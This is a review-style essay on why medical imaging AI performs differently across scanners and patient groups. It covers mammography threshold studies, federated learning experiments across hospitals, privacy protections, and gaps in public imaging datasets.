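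*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial iCAD product on 22,673 mammograms from the screening programme of the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. Six sites had taken the images in 2022 and 2023 on machines from Siemens, Philips and GE. Radiologists had found 115 cancers at screening, and another 15 were found within a year. The product gives each examination a score from 0 to 100, and the study simulated using that score alone to decide which women needed further tests.

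Blum and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. They did this once for all the machines together, which gave a threshold of 23, and once for each machine.

| Machine | Examinations | Median score | Flagged at 23 | Cancers flagged at 23 | Own threshold | Flagged | Cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 11,773 | 10 | 23.5% | 67 of 74 | 37 | 12.9% | 65 of 74 |
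| Philips | 5,764 | 3 | 5.0% | 23 of 35 | 16 | 8.4% | 27 of 35 |
| GE | 5,136 | 8 | 22.7% | 19 of 21 | 30 | 17.2% | 19 of 21 |
| All | 22,673 | 7 | 18.6% | 109 of 130 | – | 12.7% | 111 of 130 |

At the common threshold, the software flagged nearly one in four women imaged on the Siemens and GE machines but one in 20 on the Philips machine. Differences between the women do not explain this, because the average score on the Philips machine was still about ten points lower after adjustment for age, breast density, family history and other characteristics.

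With a separate threshold for each machine, the software flagged about 1,300 fewer examinations and caught two more cancers overall. On the Siemens machine, the number of flagged examinations fell by nearly half, but the software caught two fewer cancers. On the Philips machine, it flagged more examinations and caught four more cancers, but still missed eight of the 35. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using such software on some machines.

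That conclusion is based on few cases. At the Siemens miss rate, the software would have missed about four of the 35 cancers, and chance could account for the other four misses. The Youden index also led to a stricter threshold on the Philips machine, where the software flagged a smaller share of women than on the other two. A lower threshold there would probably have caught more cancers but caused more false alarms. The results for separate thresholds also somewhat overstate the software's performance, because the team chose and tested the thresholds on the same women.

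The radiologists did better than the software overall, with a sensitivity of 88.5% and a specificity of 97.4%, but the comparison favours them, since most of the cancers were counted only because radiologists found them. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, the Swedish study of Philips and GE machines, measured the size of this effect. The radiologists' sensitivity was 93% when the researchers counted cancers diagnosed within one year of the mammogram and 54% when they counted those diagnosed within three. The three AI systems in that study were less sensitive than the radiologists on the one-year count and matched them on the three-year count.

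### How a shift in scores defeats a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold can miss cancers because all the scores have shifted, which leaves the AUC unchanged, or because the software is worse at separating women with cancer from healthy women. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening, 50 of them with cancer, and the software flags every score of 45 or more. On machine A, scores average 30 for healthy women and 50 for women with cancer, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Compared with machine A, every score is 10 points lower on machine B and 10 points higher on machine C. On machine D, only the women with cancer score lower.

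| Machine | Average, healthy | Average, cancer | AUC | Healthy women flagged | Cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 0.92 | 665 | 35 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 0.92 | 62 | 15 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 0.92 | 3,070 | 47 |
| D | 30 | 40 | 0.76 | 665 | 15 |

The software misses most of the cancers on machine B, finding only 15, and produces more false alarms on machine C than the clinic can handle. It also finds only 15 cancers on machine D. Lowering the threshold to 35 raises the number found to 35 on both B and D. It then flags 665 healthy women on B, the same number as on A, but 3,070 on D. Calibrating the threshold to local scores therefore fully corrects the problem on B, while D needs a better model.

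The Philips machine in St. Gallen mostly resembles B. Its scores were lower for women overall and for those whose cancer the radiologists had found, whose median score was 28, compared with 75 on the Siemens machine. At its own best threshold, its Youden index was 0.69, compared with 0.75 for Siemens and 0.74 for GE, which suggests a smaller type D problem as well.

An earlier evaluation in Scotland, which Blum and colleagues cite, is a clear case of type C. Another commercial product, Mia, had an AUC of 0.95 on 55,916 screening examinations, but at its preset threshold it would have recalled 48% of the women, compared with the 5% the screening service actually recalled. New thresholds based on local examinations reduced the software's recall rate to 13%, but also reduced the share of screen-detected cancers it caught from 98% to 91%.

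Mia's developer had trained the product on images from four manufacturers, including the maker of the Scottish machines, though its earlier calibration had covered only an older model from that maker. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) simulated the product's use as one of two readers on 275,900 cases from seven sites, two countries and four equipment makers, and found this arrangement no worse than two human readers for any maker or site. These results did not guarantee that the product's threshold would be usable on a newer model.

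### Why the Philips scores were low

According to an iCAD executive, the company trained the product in the Swiss study on about six million images from more than 100 sites in the United States and Europe, including Switzerland. Most came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and colleagues therefore suspect that the software had seen too few Philips images. If they are right, even a collection from more than 100 sites can include too few images from the brand of scanner a hospital uses.

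Other possible causes include image processing, breast positioning and the machine's detector. The three systems in the Swedish study did better on Philips images than on GE images, so Philips images are not harder for AI in general. The systems also gave Philips images higher scores, not lower ones, as shown by the 13% to 33% drop in cancers detected when the researchers set the threshold on Philips images and applied it to GE images. A screening programme therefore cannot copy a correction for a particular machine from one AI product to another.

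Calibration data must also represent the women the programme screens. When researchers in one of the Swedish simulations set the threshold using cancers from women aged up to 55 and healthy women over 55, false positives in the full population rose by 95% to 160%. Even leaving out the small group of women with the densest breasts raised them by 27% to 35%.

### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence that such products can help patients comes from a randomised trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published its full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas to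 help the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, with a specificity of 98.5% in both. The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of 0.88 has a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial still met its goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

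ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the case counts behind the gain in sensitivity. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group (338 versus 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm.

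*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim trial report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes Transpara 1.7.0, which its developer trained and tested on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries and several equipment makers. This fits the view that varied data produce a model that works in ordinary practice, but the trial did not compare Transpara with a model trained on less varied data, so it cannot show how much the variety contributed.

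The trial was much less varied than the training data. All four sites, in south-west Sweden, used the GE Senographe Pristina, and 16 mostly experienced radiologists read all the images at a single centre. The Swiss study used the same GE model, on which the iCAD product flagged 19 of 21 cancers. If St. Gallen had used only that model, Blum and colleagues would not have found the problem with Philips machines. A successful trial on one machine is weak evidence that a system will work on another, even within the same country.

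The Swedish team also used scores from its own population to set a cutoff of 9.8 for a special flag, intended for the 1% of examinations with the highest risk. The developer had designed the standard scale so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score, but in the interim results only 7.2% received a 10.

The trial's use of AI made such errors less dangerous. If a woman's score was too low, her images did not go to a second radiologist, but at least one still examined them. In the Swiss simulation, a low score ended the process. Lång and colleagues expect differences in algorithms and image processing to matter less than differences between radiologists. Their trial could not test this because it used only one algorithm and one type of machine.

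Repeating such a trial for every combination of product and machine would be too expensive, and few products have had even one. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that three of 1,059 radiology AI devices cleared in the United States had a registered prospective trial. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026) cites a higher count, based on the manufacturers' documents, of 33 out of 717 devices with some form of prospective test.

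### Eye screening in Thailand

In 2018 and 2019, Google tested software for detecting diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) in Thai clinics. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) is based on observations at 11 of the clinics. Nurses photographed the back of each patient's eye and sent the image to the software, which returned a result within minutes. Previously, they had often waited weeks for a specialist's opinion.

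Google designed the software to reject unclear photographs instead of assessing them. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Most of the clinics had no room they could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the photographs came out dim. Under the study's rules, a patient with a rejected photograph had to see an eye specialist elsewhere. This could mean a long journey and a day without pay, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. Slow internet connections also delayed screening. At one clinic, a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened that day from 200 to 100.

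Google's team then changed the rules so that specialists reviewed the rejected photographs before patients had to travel. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reported on a larger study of 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand, which ran until March 2020. The software detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the images, at almost the same specificity. In 2024 Google licensed the software to partners in Thailand and India, and the partners planned six million screenings over ten years.

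### What manufacturers disclose

A hospital could anticipate some of these problems if it knew which machines and patients a product's training data came from, but it usually cannot find out. iCAD has published no detailed description of its training data, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German study of Transpara, describes the details of that product's training data as proprietary.

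Public regulatory documents contain more detail about how manufacturers tested a product than about how they trained it, but even the testing details are sparse. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the public summaries of 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by 2023, about three quarters of them for radiology. Only 18.4% gave the locations of the test sites, with a median of four sites, and 4.5% described the patients' demographics. Reporting may be improving. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 15.5% of summaries for devices authorised in 2024 gave race or ethnicity.

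Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, searched 1,105 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence of trustworthiness. They excluded 586 that had no relevant evidence and report that 33.5% of the rest, or 174 summaries, documented a test across several institutions, devices or outside datasets. Those 174 are 16% of the full 1,105. A manufacturer may have given the FDA evidence that the summary omits, but a hospital choosing a product cannot see it.

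Japan's regulator requires a package insert for each product. Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, read the inserts of all 20 AI products approved there for radiology by the end of 2024. None gave the age, sex and ethnicity or nationality of the test patients. For tests of the software on its own, four inserts named the scanner makers, and three of those gave separate results for each maker.

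One product that detects lung nodules on CT had a sensitivity of 65% to 69% on scanners from each of four makers, but it raised 2.9 false alarms per patient on Siemens scanners and 1.3 on Canon scanners. A Japanese hospital with Siemens scanners can learn from the product's insert to expect more false alarms than it would with Canon scanners, although all the test patients were American.

### Monitoring after installation

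A threshold that works at installation can stop working later. During the Scottish evaluation, the maker of the mammography machines upgraded the machines' software, and the share of women whom Mia would have recalled roughly tripled. The AI product had not changed, and the human readers carried on as before. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* lists new scanning protocols and changes in disease prevalence, such as those during the COVID-19 pandemic, as further causes of this kind of drift.

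Hospitals can detect a shift in scores quickly and cheaply by tracking the share of examinations that the software flags on each machine every month. They don't need to know which patients have cancer. This check would have revealed both the Scottish upgrade and the low scores on the Philips machine in St. Gallen, which neither the radiologists nor the programme knew about before the study.

The count does not reveal a loss of accuracy like the one on machine D in the example above, because the software still flags about as many women as before. To detect such a loss, a hospital has to compare the scores with later diagnoses, which is slow because cancers are rare in screening. It takes about 80 cancers to reliably detect a fall in sensitivity from 88% to 77%, the difference between the Siemens and Philips machines at their own thresholds. Collecting that many on the Philips machine in St.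 Gallen would take between four and five years. Screening programmes with the same machine and software version could detect the fall sooner by combining their scores and diagnoses, without exchanging images.

Updates to the AI product need checking too. A hospital can run the old and new versions on stored examinations. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara this way, using 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The MASAI team is keeping its mammograms for the same purpose. The FDA lets manufacturers agree in advance on how they will change a product and test the changes, but only 16.7% of the devices authorised in 2024 reported such a plan.

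### Which failures more training data could have prevented

The Philips mammography machine in St. Gallen is the best candidate for a case where too little training data led to missed cancers. At the common threshold, the software missed 12 of the 35 cancers imaged on that machine. A separate threshold recovered four of them. Judging by its results on Siemens images, the software would probably have missed about four on any machine. Training on more Philips images might have caught the remaining four or so, if the shortfall was not due to chance. The amount of extra data needed might be small, since the Moorfields eye system adapted to a new device with only 152 extra scans, but nobody has retrained the mammography software to test this.

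More training data would probably not have helped much in Scotland, because the software already separated sick from healthy women very well and its developer could not have collected images from an upgrade that did not yet exist. The remedy was a set of about 16,000 local examinations with known outcomes, followed by new thresholds after the upgrade. Many screening centres would struggle to assemble such a set or to analyse it without help.

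Training on dim photographs might have let Google's software accept some of the images it rejected in Thailand. That training could not have recovered detail the camera did not capture, improved the internet connection or shortened the distance to the nearest eye specialist.

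## Experiments in training across hospitals without moving the scans

A developer who needs scans from other machines or other kinds of patient usually has to persuade hospitals to release copies. With federated learning, the scans stay where they are, and several sites train one model by exchanging model updates. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) introduced and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted to train models on private data held on people's phones.

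### One round of training

A central server coordinates the training in rounds:

1. The server sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own scans, often for one pass through all of them.
3. Each hospital sends back its new weights, the adjustable numbers in the model.
4. The server averages the weights from all the hospitals, which gives the model for the next round.

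The usual rule, federated averaging, gives each hospital influence in proportion to its number of training cases:

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

Here K is the number of hospitals, n₁ is the number of cases at the first hospital, and w₁ is the value of one weight after training there. Suppose that weight starts the round at 0.50 and three hospitals train the model.

| Hospital | Scans | Weight after local training | Scans × weight |
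|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.56 | 336 |
| B | 300 | 0.44 | 132 |
| C | 100 | 0.80 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | – | 548 |

The new weight is 548/1,000, or 0.548. Training at C changed the weight a lot, but C has only a tenth of the scans. A plain average, which some projects use, would give C as much influence as A and produce a weight of 0.60.

If every hospital took one training step on all its scans before the hospitals averaged their models, the simplest training method would give exactly the same result as training on pooled scans. But the hospitals would have to exchange the whole model at every step. Instead, they take many steps in each round before averaging. McMahan and colleagues found that this reduced the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. But the models drift apart between averages if the hospitals' data differ.

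### Brain tumours at 71 sites

Glioblastoma is the most common malignant brain tumour in adults, but it affects only about three in 100,000 people, so no single hospital sees many cases. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) trained a network to outline these tumours using MRI scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents.

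Those totals include the test patients. Six sites, with 590 patients, took no part in training, and the team held back a fifth of the cases from the other sites. That leaves about 4,600 training cases from 65 sites. The team compared the federated model with a model trained on 231 public cases from 16 sites. The public-data model was also the starting point for the federated model.

| Part of the tumour | Dice of public model at participating sites | Federated gain at participating sites | Federated gain at the six other sites |
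|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour (the most active part) | 0.63 | 27% | 15% |
| Tumour core (the target of surgery) | 0.62 | 33% | 27% |
| Whole tumour, with surrounding swelling | 0.75 | 16% | 16% |

The gains are relative, so a 33% gain on a Dice score of 0.62 raises it to about 0.82. The paper's abstract gives 23% for the whole tumour, but its results section gives 16%. The last column is the fairer comparison because the participating sites, shown in the middle column, had helped to train the federated model but not the public one. The middle column therefore compares an internal test of the federated model with an external test of the public one.

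### Oxygen needs at 20 institutions

*Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021) describes the other well-known experiment, which trained EXAM, a model that predicts how much oxygen support an emergency patient will need after 24 and 72 hours. It uses a chest X-ray and about 20 other facts, such as age, vital signs and blood tests. The chip company NVIDIA organised the study, which had 16,148 cases from 20 institutions. Hospital recruitment began in March 2020, and the model was public by the end of October.

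For the 24-hour prediction, models trained at one site had an average AUC of 0.795 on that site's own patients and 0.667 across all the sites' patients. EXAM averaged 0.920. Some of the single-site models were easy to beat because their hospitals had very few severe cases to train on, and one site's test set contained only two.

EXAM also provides less evidence about scanner differences than its size suggests. The part of the network that processes the X-ray had already been trained on CheXpert, the Stanford collection, and the team got the best results by keeping it fixed. Federated training changed only how the model combined image features with the other patient data.

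Dayan and colleagues then tested EXAM at three more hospitals, where its average AUC was 0.944 at 24 hours and 0.924 at 72 hours. All three are in Massachusetts and share an ethics board with five of the hospitals that supplied training data, so this was a fairly easy external test. EXAM had no regulatory approval when the paper appeared, and its developers restricted it to research.

### More patients or more variety

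Both studies compare many sites with few, so they are evidence for the diversity claim, but the amount of training data also rose. In the glioblastoma study, the federated model had about four times as many training sites as the public model and 25 times as many training cases.

An intermediate result in that study is more informative. Pati and colleagues first trained a model on 2,471 cases from 35 sites, and it performed much better than the public model. The full federation had more than twice as many cases and nearly twice as many training sites, but its model was not significantly better on 154 patients from sites outside the training set. The labels may be the reason. The 35-site model already agreed with the reference outlines about as well as experts agree with one another, so the test could hardly have detected further improvement.

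The team also had the four largest sites each train a separate model, starting from the public one, and averaged the four models' outputs. This combination did not differ significantly from the full federated model, though the four sites held only about a third of the data. This fits the earlier finding that a few sources often provide most of the benefit of variety. But each of the four models reflected more than one site's data, since it started from a model trained on data from the 16 public sites.

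In the EXAM study, the correlation between a hospital's number of cases and how well its own model performed at other hospitals was 0.43 for the 24-hour prediction and 0.62 for the 72-hour one. Size therefore accounts for 18% to 38% of the variance in the models' performance. The rest could come from the variety of the data, the mix of mild and severe cases, or chance, as there were fewer than 20 models to compare.

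A Brazilian study of patient records rather than scans suggests that the benefit comes more from volume than from variety. In *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025) compared federated and local models at 21 hospitals. Federated training raised the average AUC by 0.060 for a neural network but by only 0.002 for logistic regression, a simple model that needs few cases. The large gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. If variety were the main benefit, logistic regression and the larger hospitals would probably have gained more. However, the models were compared at hospitals that had joined the training, where variety matters least.

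None of these studies added sites while keeping the total number of cases fixed, which Fletcher and colleagues did with pooled brain scans. A federation could run that experiment quite easily by setting how many cases each hospital uses.

### Comparisons with pooled training

Federated learning can provide the benefit of varied data only if the averaged model learns about as much as one trained on all the scans in one place. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) cites encouraging early work by Sheller and colleagues, in which a federated brain tumour model reached 99% of the performance of a model trained on pooled data.

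Newer comparisons have conflicting results. The table draws on four of them: *Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar and Mandibular* (2026), on whether a wisdom tooth overlaps the canal that carries the jaw's nerve; *Cyst-X* (2025), on the cancer risk of pancreatic cysts; *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists*, on estimating age from brain scans; and *Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis*, on the spread of pancreatic cancer.

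| Task | Measure | Single site | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom teeth, X-ray | AUC | 0.672 | 0.757 | 0.831 |
| Pancreatic cysts, T1 MRI | AUC | – | 0.793 | 0.787 |
| Pancreatic cysts, T2 MRI | AUC | – | 0.796 | 0.813 |
| Age, brain MRI | Average error in years (lower is better) | – | 6.08 | 7.02 |
| Cancer in lymph nodes, CT, Berlin patients | Balanced accuracy (0.5 is guessing) | 0.386 | 0.418–0.500 | 0.554 |

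In the dental study, federated training achieved about half the improvement that pooling did, but for brain age it did better than pooling. The brain age result is surprising because the pooled model had the same scans without the complications of averaging. It may simply mean that the pooled model could have been trained better.

The lymph-node paper concludes that its federated method recovers much of the pooled model's performance, but its results for Berlin do not support this. None of the five federated versions did better than guessing there, and even the pooled model was only slightly better.

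The cyst results look less reassuring when the predictions are combined. The researchers split their patients into five groups and trained five times, testing on a different group each time. The T2 figures in the table are averages of the five AUCs. When the researchers ranked all the patients in a single list, the AUC was 0.782 for pooled training and 0.657 for federated training. The likely reason for the gap is that the five federated models scored patients on different scales, so a high score from one meant the same as a middling score from another. A hospital that used such a model might have to set a new alarm threshold after every retraining.

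Averaging may also favour typical patients. *Federated training performs as well as centralized for 3D Latent Diffusion* (2026) compared two models that generate artificial brain scans, one trained by federated learning and the other on pooled data. The federated model matched the other on most measures but reproduced fewer of the atypical brains found in real data. If diagnostic models behave the same way, federated learning would lose some of the variety that hospitals join to gain. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, likewise warns of unexpected imbalances in accuracy.

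The cyst study was a simulation, in which researchers divide a dataset on their own computers and treat each part as a hospital. The brain-age study trained across real centres in Brussels, Greifswald and Prague. *Real-World Federated Learning in Radiology* (Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues, 2024) notes that most federated learning studies in radiology are simulations.

### When hospitals pull in different directions

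Averaging models trained at separate hospitals can give a worse result than pooling the scans. In a simple example, two hospitals have equal numbers of scans and train a model with one weight, w. The penalty at hospital A is w², which is lowest at w = 0, and the penalty at hospital B is 9(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. Pooled training minimises the sum of the penalties, giving w = 0.9 and a total penalty of 0.9. In federated training, if each hospital trains until its own penalty is zero, A returns 0 and B returns 1. The average is 0.5, where the total penalty is 2.5. Further rounds do not help, because the hospitals return the same weights each time.

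One remedy is to average more often. Another, called FedProx, adds a term to each hospital's penalty that discourages it from moving far from the value w₀ that the server sent:

(μ/2)(w − w₀)²

With μ = 18, the rounds in this example settle at 0.83, much closer to the pooled answer. A larger μ brings the result even closer but slows training. The cyst study used FedProx for the federated results in the table.

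Real hospitals differ in their scanners, in how common the disease is, and in how they label scans. Bujotzek and colleagues trained a model at six German university hospitals to outline three kinds of abnormality on lung CT. Radiologists at three of the hospitals drew the outlines by hand, while those at the other three corrected outlines drawn by software. Expanding the federation from three similar hospitals to all six did not improve every measure for either group. Bujotzek and colleagues conclude that adding sites at random can make a model worse.

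The best results came from combining the federated model with each hospital's own model. At the three hospitals with hand-drawn outlines, this gave an average Dice score of 0.47. A hospital could do almost as well without joining, since combining its own model with one that the other two had trained gave 0.46. The study had no model trained on pooled data for comparison.

Inconsistent labels are harder to find when nobody can look at all the scans. In the glioblastoma study, every site received the same written instructions, software and example images, and neuroradiologists were supposed to correct an automatic outline of each tumour. One site still supplied faulty outlines, which the team discovered only after training, when the model scored poorly at that site. The site had 46 cases, too few to noticeably harm the shared model.

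Federated training does not prevent a model from learning shortcuts. Zech and colleagues found with pooled X-rays that a model can exploit differences in prevalence by recognising the hospital. Averaging does not remove those differences, and federated training with one step per round is the same as pooled training, so it learns the same shortcut. *The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (Roth and Bakas, 2026) makes this problem part of a contest. Entrants must train a federated model to distinguish two kinds of brain tumour, although the kind of tumour is closely tied to the hospital that supplied the scan.

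### What model updates can reveal

Keeping scans in the hospital does not guarantee that they stay private, because the model updates are computed from them. Suppose the first layer of a network multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. One training step on one image changes the constant by some number c and each weight by c·xᵢ. If the constant changes by 0.50 and three weights change by 0.10, 0.45 and 0.20, anyone who sees the update can divide the weight changes by 0.50 to recover the pixel values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4.

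Attackers can sometimes reconstruct training images from model updates, although this is much harder when an update combines the contributions of thousands of images over many training steps. A finished model can also reveal something about the patients whose data it was trained on.

Pati and colleagues encrypted the connections and ran the averaging inside secure hardware that keeps the individual updates confidential. They considered this sufficient because the sites trusted one another. A stronger form of encryption lets the server average updates without decrypting them. It does not reduce accuracy, but it can make the messages much larger and training slower. Encryption does not limit what the finished model reveals about its training data.

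Added noise can protect both the updates and the finished model. The standard definition of this protection, differential privacy, requires that adding or removing one patient changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 1, for example, a result that had a probability of 10% without a patient's scan could have a probability of at most 27% with it. (Practical versions usually allow a tiny chance of exceeding the limit.)

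To do this, a hospital can cap each patient's contribution to the update at a length C, add up the contributions, add random noise in proportion to C, and divide by the number of patients. Noise with a standard deviation of 2C falls to 0.002C after division at a hospital with 1,000 patients, but only to 0.04C at one with 50. The noise is 20 times as large at the small hospital, and small hospitals tend to gain most from federated training.

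Shi and colleagues describe a 2019 brain tumour experiment, on scans from 13 institutions, in which differential privacy lowered accuracy but left the model usable. The EXAM team found that sending only the largest 25% of the weight changes preserved performance. This reduces the information leaving the hospital but does not provide the guarantee that differential privacy does.

### Staff, hardware and contracts

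Federated learning removes the work of copying scans but adds other work, much of it at the hospitals. The German study used a network called RACOON, which put a server in each of the country's 38 university hospitals. Every hospital needed a contract with the project, IT staff to install and connect the software, and radiologists to label scans to a common specification. The project also had to decide whether a trained model counts as patient data, and concluded that it does not.

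Hospital networks are designed to block outside computers. Some of the German hospitals restricted access so tightly that the team had to provide a version of the software that could be installed offline. In *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026), a two-hospital study of children's radiotherapy, firewalls prevented any direct connection, so the hospitals exchanged their models through a cloud storage service.

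The computers are less of an obstacle. The glioblastoma study required a graphics card with at least 11 gigabytes of memory at each site, and 88% of the sites that answered a survey had used a dedicated workstation. Training took 73 rounds, though the model hardly changed after the 42nd. In Germany, faster hospitals sat idle while slower ones finished, and routine events such as a nightly backup caused training runs to fail. When the software failed on a hospital's scans, engineers could not inspect the data themselves, so they had to work through the problem with local staff.

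Pati and colleagues had to answer questions from information security officers, test each site's connection and train people to label consistently. They warn that this work will remain a huge obstacle without better automated tools. A lasting network spreads this work over many projects. According to the Network of University Medicine's *RACOON reports on successes and looks forward to the extension*, projects on the German system can analyse data either at the hospitals or centrally.

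## Surveys of the scans that researchers can obtain

Few researchers can train on scans from dozens of hospitals, either through a federation or by pooling copies. Most download datasets that others have released. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* checked 46 papers from the 2023 and 2024 meetings of a conference on deep learning for medical images and found that 37 used public datasets. Public datasets therefore largely determine which patients and scanners research models learn from.

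### Where the patients come from

*Geographic Distribution of US Cohorts Used to Train Deep Learning Algorithms* (Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, 2020) is the best-known count, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It examined studies from 2015 to 2019 in radiology, pathology, ophthalmology and three other specialties. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, 71% of the American studies that revealed where their patients came from used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and about 60% used patients only from those states. About a fifth of Americans live in those three states. Thirteen other states contributed a little data and 34 contributed none.

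This count shows where research hospitals are but gives little information about scanners, because hospitals in Nebraska and Boston buy their machines from the same few manufacturers. Gaps are more likely in patients, referral habits and the age of the equipment.

Published research has since become much less American. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (2025) reviewed 390 clinical AI studies, not all of them about imaging. About 32% came from China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, 22% from the European Union and 18% from the United States. South America accounted for 3%, and India and Pakistan together for 2%. The review had no separate category for Africa.

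The most detailed recent count covers only eye imaging. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) looked at commercial products for reading eye images in Europe, Australia and the United States. The studies that tested these products used 192 datasets from 31 countries. The United States supplied 39, China 27, and Britain and India 15 each. A quarter of the datasets (48) came from low- and middle-income countries, where more than four fifths of the world's people live. China and India, which the World Bank places in that group, account for 42 of the 48, leaving about six for Africa, Latin America and the rest of the developing world.

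These were test datasets, and products may have been trained on a different mix. Eye photographs are cheap to take, so this is probably one of the better-covered kinds of imaging. For MRI, *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (2026) cites a review of 110 datasets that found none from low- or middle-income countries. The article proposes India's MIDAS programme as a model for closing the gap. MIDAS builds open datasets from Indian patients and grades them on how representative, well documented, technically sound and well governed they are.

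### Age, sex and ethnicity

Many datasets do not record patients' demographics. In the eye-imaging review, 53% of datasets gave the patients' ages, 51% their sex and 21% their ethnicity. Of the 390 clinical studies, 31% gave no breakdown by gender and 84% gave none by ethnicity, though only 44% of the American studies omitted ethnicity. Some of that difference arises because hospitals in many countries do not routinely record ethnicity. HealthITAnalytics reported on an analysis of 23 imaging competitions in which 61% of the data lacked information such as race, age and sex.

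Children are the clearest case of a group that is missing and not just unrecorded. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* examined 180 public datasets, of which 117 gave enough information about age. Those 117 covered 489,743 patients, and 4,558 of them, or 0.9%, were under 18. Across seven American healthcare systems, children account for about 4% of imaging examinations. (The comparison is rough, because one figure counts patients and the other counts examinations.)

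The shortage varies enormously with the type of scan:

| Type of image | Adult images per child image |
|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 6 |
| X-ray | 47 |
| MRI | 295 |
| CT | 302 |
| Photograph of the back of the eye | 2,456 |

Even the better figures for children depend on very few datasets. One heart ultrasound dataset supplied all the children's ultrasound images, and one collection of hand X-rays, made for estimating bone age, supplied 70% of the children's X-rays. Neither helps a developer who wants to detect pneumonia in children. Because there are too few children's scans of any kind, the lack of volume and the lack of diversity are the same problem here.

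### Sixty-seven radiology foundation models

Foundation models need the most images, so their training sets show how many images a well-resourced team can collect. In *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology*, Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues (2026) reviewed 67 journal articles on these models published up to March 2026. They all work for Quibim, a Spanish imaging company.

Of the 67 studies, 56 used data from several centres and seven used data from one. These figures may overstate how far the field has moved beyond single-hospital training, because the review counted "data sources or institutions", so a team that downloaded two public datasets would qualify as multicentre. Thirty-seven studies used only public data, and all but one of those counted as multicentre. Another 14 combined public and private data, and 12 used only private data. Many of the 56 probably drew on the same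 few public collections.

Data from a single centre can also be quite varied. Three of the seven single-centre models used brain MRI from 14 scanners within one institution, and for one of them the scanners came from five manufacturers. The number of centres can therefore overstate or understate scanner diversity.

Most of the datasets were not very large by the standards of foundation models. Among the studies that used three-dimensional scans of a single type or dimension, only two had more than 100,000 scans. Brain imaging dominated, while the heart, children, pregnancy and the joints had little or no coverage.

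Testing was narrower than training. Only 23 studies tested a model across centres, and four did so across scanners according to the review's text, although its detailed table marks at least two more. Vergara-Richart and colleagues write that demographic diversity is "often insufficiently reported", but they do not count how many studies reported it. The nearest figure is for fairness, which 34 of the 67 studies addressed, but the standard for that was low. One study qualified because its scans came from several manufacturers' machines, which is unrelated to patient demographics.

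The review excluded preprints and any model trained on text as well as images, so it leaves out systems such as MedImageInsight. Its figure for private data may therefore not apply to the largest models, several of which come from companies or hospitals with their own archives.

### The chest X-ray collections behind many models

Many studies use the same five chest X-ray collections. *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* lists their contents. "Healthy" means the share of images without a finding.

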